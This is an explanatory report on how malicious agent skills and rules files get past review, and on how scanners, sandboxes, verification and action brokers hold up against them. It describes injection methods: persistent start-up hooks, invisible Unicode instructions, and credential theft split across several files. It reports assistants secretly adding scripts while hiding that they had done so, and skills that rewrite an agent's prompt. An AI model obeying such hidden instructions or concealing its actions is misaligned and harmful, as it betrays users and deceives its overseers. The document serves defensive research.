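The poisoned benchmarks led agents to write bad instructions in plain words that a reviewer could read. Other changes are harder to judge, because a reviewer can read and sign the files and still not know what the agent will do.

### Four gaps between approved files and behaviour

Code can build or download more code. Suppose the invented company's clean-up script joins several pieces of text into a database command while it runs. The reviewer approved the pieces, but no file contains the finished command. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill named project-init, whose setup script added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. From then on, every session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

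An agent can also fetch its instructions at run time. A skill might contain one line directing the agent to follow the team's current checklist at a web address. The skill's digest covers the address but not the contents of the page, so whoever controls the page can change the checklist after the review.

Sometimes the approved files contain all the relevant text, but the reviewer can't see or readily understand it. A rules file might include a sentence in characters that editors don't display but the model still receives. Visible text can also mislead. Wheeler calls source code designed to look harmless "maliciously misleading code".

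Finally, files that look harmless separately can do harm together. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for troubleshooting remote access. Its instructions direct the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's cloud credentials into the bundle, and a script uploads the result. Each step fits the skill's stated purpose, so a reviewer has to connect the three files to notice the theft.

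More digests would help with code and instructions that arrive at run time, because the harness could refuse anything that doesn't match an approved digest. They wouldn't help with invisible text or scattered pieces, because the signature already covers every byte of those and the weakness is in the review.

### Text that people and models read differently

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described an attack called Trojan Source. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes invisible controls for text direction, which Arabic and Hebrew need. An attacker can use them to make an editor show parts of a line in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A security check might then look like working code when it is part of a comment, which the compiler skips. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies this to agents, where a person may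 approve a command that differs from the one on the screen.

In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) presented a related attack, which the security company Pillar named the "Rules File Backdoor". The attacker puts invisible instructions into the rules files that Copilot and Cursor load. According to SC Media, the hidden text in Pillar's demonstration included an instruction to add an external script to web pages, a claim that this was company policy, and an instruction not to mention it. When asked for a web page, both assistants added the script and didn't mention it in their replies. Pillar informed Cursor in February 2025 and GitHub in March. Cursor replied that the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its platform.

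Attackers can hide instructions in more places when they target an agent rather than a compiler, because the agent's model also reads comments, which a compiler ignores.

Approval screens have the same weakness. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares eight techniques for hiding attacks in tool descriptions. Only one got past human review, and it used characters that fonts don't visibly display. The person approving the tool saw nothing unusual, but the model received the hidden text. A signature on such a description would verify, because it covers the invisible characters too.

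Rehberger found with Copilot that hidden instructions don't always work. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that tool access makes a large difference, because an agent that can run code can decode characters the model would otherwise ignore.

This is the easiest of the four gaps to narrow, since a program can list every character in a file without understanding the text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned version, raising an alert if they differ, and displaying invisible characters in code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* warns against deleting all zero-width characters, because some Indian scripts and emoji need them. The company's `settings.json` needs only basic Latin characters, so its harness could reject a file that contains anything else. Character filters like this would not catch misleading code written in ordinary letters.

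### Why no detector can be perfect

A scanner that always recognised harmful code would close most of these gaps, but mathematics rules it out. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave an early argument of this kind for viruses, programs that spread by infecting other programs. Suppose a procedure *D* correctly decides, for every program, whether it is a virus. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out a program, *CV*, that runs *D* on itself and then does the opposite of what *D* predicts:

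$$D(CV) = \text{virus} \Rightarrow CV \text{ infects nothing}, \qquad D(CV) = \text{not a virus} \Rightarrow CV \text{ infects}$$

Whichever answer *D* gives is wrong, so no such procedure exists.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. To see why, let *p* be any calculation that touches no files, and suppose a program runs *p* and then changes `ask` to `allow`. The program changes the setting only if *p* finishes, so a perfect detector of that change could determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

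Both results concern a detector that always answers and is right about every program. They don't rule out a checker that rejects some safe programs. If *S* is the set of safe programs, no procedure can accept exactly *S*, but a procedure can accept a smaller set *A* with

$$A \subseteq S$$

For example, a checker might accept only scripts that use commands from a short approved list. Every script it accepts is safe, but it also rejects some safe scripts.

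The results also don't prevent a system from limiting what a program may do. A program without network access can't upload a file, however its code works. The operating system decides on each request as it comes, so it doesn't have to predict the program's behaviour. Evans (2017) similarly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders have to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

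Attackers can beat a real scanner without using Cohen's paradox. If the scanner is public, they can run it on their own drafts and release the first one that passes.

### Instructions depend on the model

The effect of a sentence in a skill depends on which model reads it and on the rest of the conversation, whereas the effect of a line of ordinary code is defined by the programming language. An approved skill file may therefore be harmless with one model but harmful with another, even though its digest hasn't changed.

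*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ran malicious skills in a sandbox with planted credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a credential in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 12 of 236. This isn't a fair ranking, because the models received partly different samples and both are now old. The results still illustrate why a team should test its skills again when it changes models.

Even confirming that an instruction is malicious can be hard. Guo and colleagues generated candidate attacks for their benchmark and ran each one with a coding agent in a monitored sandbox. They could confirm 94.5% of the attacks that relied on code, but only 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions. The figure was 62.5% for instructions hidden in comments, invisible characters or lookalike letters.

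Code attacks left traces such as network connections and changed files. Most instruction attacks left none, so another language model had to judge the agent's reply. That model counted an attack as confirmed whether the agent followed the instruction or recognised and refused it, so the 75.8% is not a success rate.

The results of scanners that use a language model also depend on which model they use. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their detector, MalSkills, with five models on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. It caught 95 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but caught 71 and wrongly flagged 5 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

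### What scanners catch without running a skill

SkillsMetric, the scanner that Chen, Ji and colleagues built, doesn't use a language model or run the skill. It looks for dangerous commands, unusual statistics, paths from sensitive data to the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and differences between a skill's description and its code. It combines the results into a score. The researchers tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. The table shows ten of the types:

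| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code hidden inside other data | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code disguised with RSA arithmetic | 28 | 89.3% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 82.8% |
| Encoded code | 29 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Attack split across modules | 3 | 33.3% |
| Script downloaded at run time | 29 | 27.6% |
| Changes to the system environment | 9 | 22.2% |
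| Destroying files on the computer | 11 | 0% |

Heavy obfuscation often exposed the code because it left unusual patterns. Destructive skills went undetected because they used the same delete commands as a legitimate clean-up script. Detection was also poor for downloaded scripts, where the harmful code isn't in the files the scanner reads.

Several rates are based on very few samples. Even with no detections in 11 attempts, the true detection rate for destructive skills could be as high as 24% (1 − 0.05^(1/11), at 95% confidence). The researchers made all the malicious samples themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills, and a determined attacker might disguise the attacks better.

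Overall, SkillsMetric caught 62.4% of the malicious skills. Its precision of 63.4% in that run implies about 96 false alarms, or 5% of the harmless skills. The paper also reports a precision of 89.4% from cross-validation, which would imply about 20 false alarms.

The researchers then scanned the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75%. The highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking commands. The scan left out the scripts that come with the skills, where malicious code usually is, so it can't show how common malicious skills are.

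### Scanners that use a language model

Guo and colleagues compared 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Four of them had these results:

| Scanner | Code attacks caught | Instruction attacks caught | Mixed attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
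| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

For Sentry, the paper's detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on instruction attacks, but the description does fit some of the other scanners. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of the skills that slipped biased or false content into the agent's answers, and Cisco's language-model version caught 32.1%. Legitimate skills also assign the agent a role and shape its answers, so a scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the advertised task.

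In a large marketplace, most of Sentry's alarms would be false. Wang, Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 public skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, or about 0.27%. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include about 27 malicious ones. Sentry would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 2,300 false alarms, almost 90 for each real attack. This estimate is rough, because their scan probably missed some malicious skills, and the popular skills used to measure false alarms may not be typical.

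The choice of test cases can reverse a comparison. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 that Guo and colleagues had collected from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703, and most delivered ordinary malware that antivirus programs recognise. Only 12 targeted the agent's role, goals or rules. Two skills of that kind included a script that rewrote the agent's prompt to serve a new purpose and spread to other agents.

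MalSkills, the detector by Wang, Wang and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to catch harm spread over several files. It lists sensitive operations in the instructions, settings and scripts, and traces the data that passes between them. In the diagnostic example, it would connect the credential file to the upload. On the 200 test skills, MalSkills with its best model caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner caught 96% but flagged 23%.

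Much of the advantage came from having a language model judge the connected operations in context. Without that step, the share of harmless skills flagged rose to 49%. The malicious skills all came from known attacks, so the detector might do worse on new ones.

### What running a skill adds

Running a skill in a sandbox can expose code that it downloads or builds. In the MalSkillBench tests, confirmed code attacks left a median of seven expected traces. But the researchers knew which traces to look for and wrote a request that should set off the attack, while a marketplace checking an unknown skill would not know which traces to expect or what request to use.

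A skill can also behave well until a certain date, or whenever it detects a sandbox. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the one existing tool that ran skills caught 9 of the 100 malicious ones and flagged 10 harmless ones. This is weak evidence against run-time checks, because the tool first applied fixed rules and probably discarded many malicious skills before running them.

The SkillsMetric sandbox runs give a better idea of what running a skill might add to scanning it. Claude's output contained warning words in 52.6% of runs with downloaded scripts, while the scanner detected 27.6%. The scanner did better on code hidden inside other data, detecting 92.9%, while Claude's output contained warning words in 55.6% of runs. Using both should catch more than either alone, though Claude sometimes carried out part of the attack after noticing it. None of these papers measures how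 many more attacks one of the best scanners would catch if sandbox runs were added.

### Checking generated code just before it runs

A harness could record and check each piece of generated code immediately before running it. By then, the company's clean-up script has assembled its database command, so a checker can read all of it. The harness can do the same for fetched instructions, saving the text and its digest before the model receives the text. It must then use the copy it checked, because a second download might return something different.

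The saved copy would be valuable to an investigator, who would otherwise have only the script that built the command. To stop attacks, the check still depends on a detector that makes errors like those above. Hernández and Lo Prete found that an agent may start dozens of programs for one response, so the check must also run quickly and often.

Generated code can generate more code, so the harness would need a check wherever a program can interpret text as commands. A program can include its own small interpreter, where the harness may have no check. A company could reduce this problem by allowing only a few known interpreters in the production job.

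### Keeping what the agent writes from running

A stricter rule forbids running anything the agent can write. Operating systems have long applied a similar rule to memory, where a program may write to an area or run code from it, but not both. For the nightly job, the company could keep approved code in a read-only folder and refuse to run code from anywhere else.

Marking the agent's folder as non-executable doesn't stop an approved Python interpreter from running a script there, because the operating system treats the script as data. The rule therefore has to limit which files interpreters may load. It also has to cover `settings.json`, which contains no code but controls whether commands run.

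The rule suits a production job that does the same work every night, but not the daytime coding agent, whose job is to write and test code. That agent could run its code in a sandbox without production credentials, and the code would move to the read-only folder only after review.

Notes and fetched pages are harder to exclude because the model acts on text directly, with no separate execution step. If the nightly agent reads its own memory, text it wrote yesterday can direct what it does today. A strict version of the rule would require removing the agent's memory.

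### Proving that a skill stays within its capabilities

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way for skills to reach the formal verification level. It treats a skill's scripts separately from the model that uses them.

For each script *p*, an analyser computes a set *Ê*(*p*) that contains every effect the script could have, and possibly some it couldn't. If *D* is the set of capabilities the skill declares, the script passes if

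$$E(p) \subseteq \hat{E}(p) \subseteq D$$

where *E*(*p*) is the set of effects the script can really have. This is a checker of the kind Rice's theorem allows. If a script builds code and runs it, the analyser assumes that the script could do anything, and the skill fails unless it has declared every capability. Some harmless skills will fail for this reason.

No analyser can determine in advance which requests the model might make, so Metere puts a gate in front of the tools. The gate refuses every request for an undeclared capability, even if an attacker fully controls the model. A further step searches short sequences of requests for one that would change something without an approved log entry.

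In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares two capabilities, but the analyser finds that its script also writes to a cache folder. The author then has to declare that capability too or change the script. The runtime repeats the analysis when it loads a skill, so it doesn't have to rely on the author's result.

The released program gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. It recognises effects by searching the script for known patterns of text, so it could miss an unfamiliar way of writing to a file. Then *Ê*(*p*) might not contain all of *E*(*p*), and the proof would no longer apply. The program also lists request sequences one by one, whereas the paper's example uses a solver to check sequences of 100 requests. With three capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 4¹⁰⁰ such sequences, too many to list. Metere reports 53 passing unit tests and a demonstration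 skill, but no trial on a large collection of real skills.

Even a correct proof covers only the kinds of action a skill can take. The diagnostic skill could declare that it reads files and uploads bundles, then steal credentials without exceeding its list. Declaring exact folders and addresses would make this harder, provided someone rejects any skill that lists the credentials folder. Metere also excludes secrets that the model reveals in an ordinary message, since a message uses no capability.

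### A broker that judges the action

A company can require every consequential action to go through a broker that alone holds the necessary credentials, instead of analysing the code. The broker can check a request without establishing whether it came from reviewed code, a downloaded script or an invisible instruction, because the request itself must state an operation, its target and its parameters.

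He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built such a broker for cloud services:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as opening a certain firewall port.
2. A separate service decides whether to allow it and signs a certificate for exactly that action.
3. The broker checks the signature and expiry date, and confirms that the request matches the certificate.
4. It also checks that nobody has revoked or already used the certificate, and that the target hasn't changed in a relevant way since the approval.
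5. If everything is in order, the broker creates a temporary credential, carries out the action and signs a record of the result.

He and Yu tried nine kinds of faulty request or system failure, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker rejected them all. They had built in a check for every kind, so this tests whether the checks work, not whether they cover every possible fault. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, and 137 milliseconds to firewall changes at Amazon's cloud service. Neither delay would matter for the company's nightly job.

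The guarantee fails if the agent can access the cloud service another way. He and Yu therefore configure the service to reject changes from every ordinary account, including the agent's. Temporary credentials also carry some risk, because Amazon's last at least 15 minutes and a stolen one would still work within its limits.

The broker must also judge the action that will really happen. In an example from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), someone approves a payment to a merchant's short name, and a later program has to replace the name with an account number. If the program inserts an attacker's account number and signs the result, the signature is valid and a permit issued afterwards authorises the theft. The paper's system accepts the replacement only with a signed statement from a trusted directory that the name belongs to that account.

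They tested this and related checks with 2,560 simulated attacks, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The full system allowed no harmful actions, while the best of six simpler combinations allowed a harmful action in 65.6% of the attacks. The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. The attacks came from 32 kinds of fault that the researchers had defined, and the tests used no language model, so the results don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

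A broker would greatly reduce the damage that could result from the word `allow`. The nightly agent could still run any shell command, but no command could change the production database without the broker's approval.

### When the harm lies within permitted actions

The broker has to permit some deletions because the nightly job is meant to delete old rows. Suppose downloaded code makes the job choose the wrong 400 rows from the right table. The request would still have a valid format, a permitted target and an acceptable size. He and Yu state that their broker would carry out a harmful action if the approving service had accepted it.

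The company can prevent this mistake by giving the broker the rule for which rows to delete. If the job should remove only rows older than 90 days, the broker can check each row's date and refuse to delete any others. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the broker checks a finite list of rows and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. However, someone must write the rule correctly, and the code that chooses the rows must not be able to change their dates.

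Where nobody can state a rule, the company can limit the loss by capping how many rows can be deleted each night. A cap of *L* rows still allows a loss of *nL* rows if nobody notices for *n* nights, so a cap of 1,000 allows 30,000 in 30 nights. If the broker only marks rows as deleted and keeps them for 60 days, the company could still recover all of them then.

The daytime agent is allowed to propose code, and that code may be harmful. A broker can enforce which repository the agent writes to and who must approve the change, but it can't replace code review and scanning, both of which are fallible.
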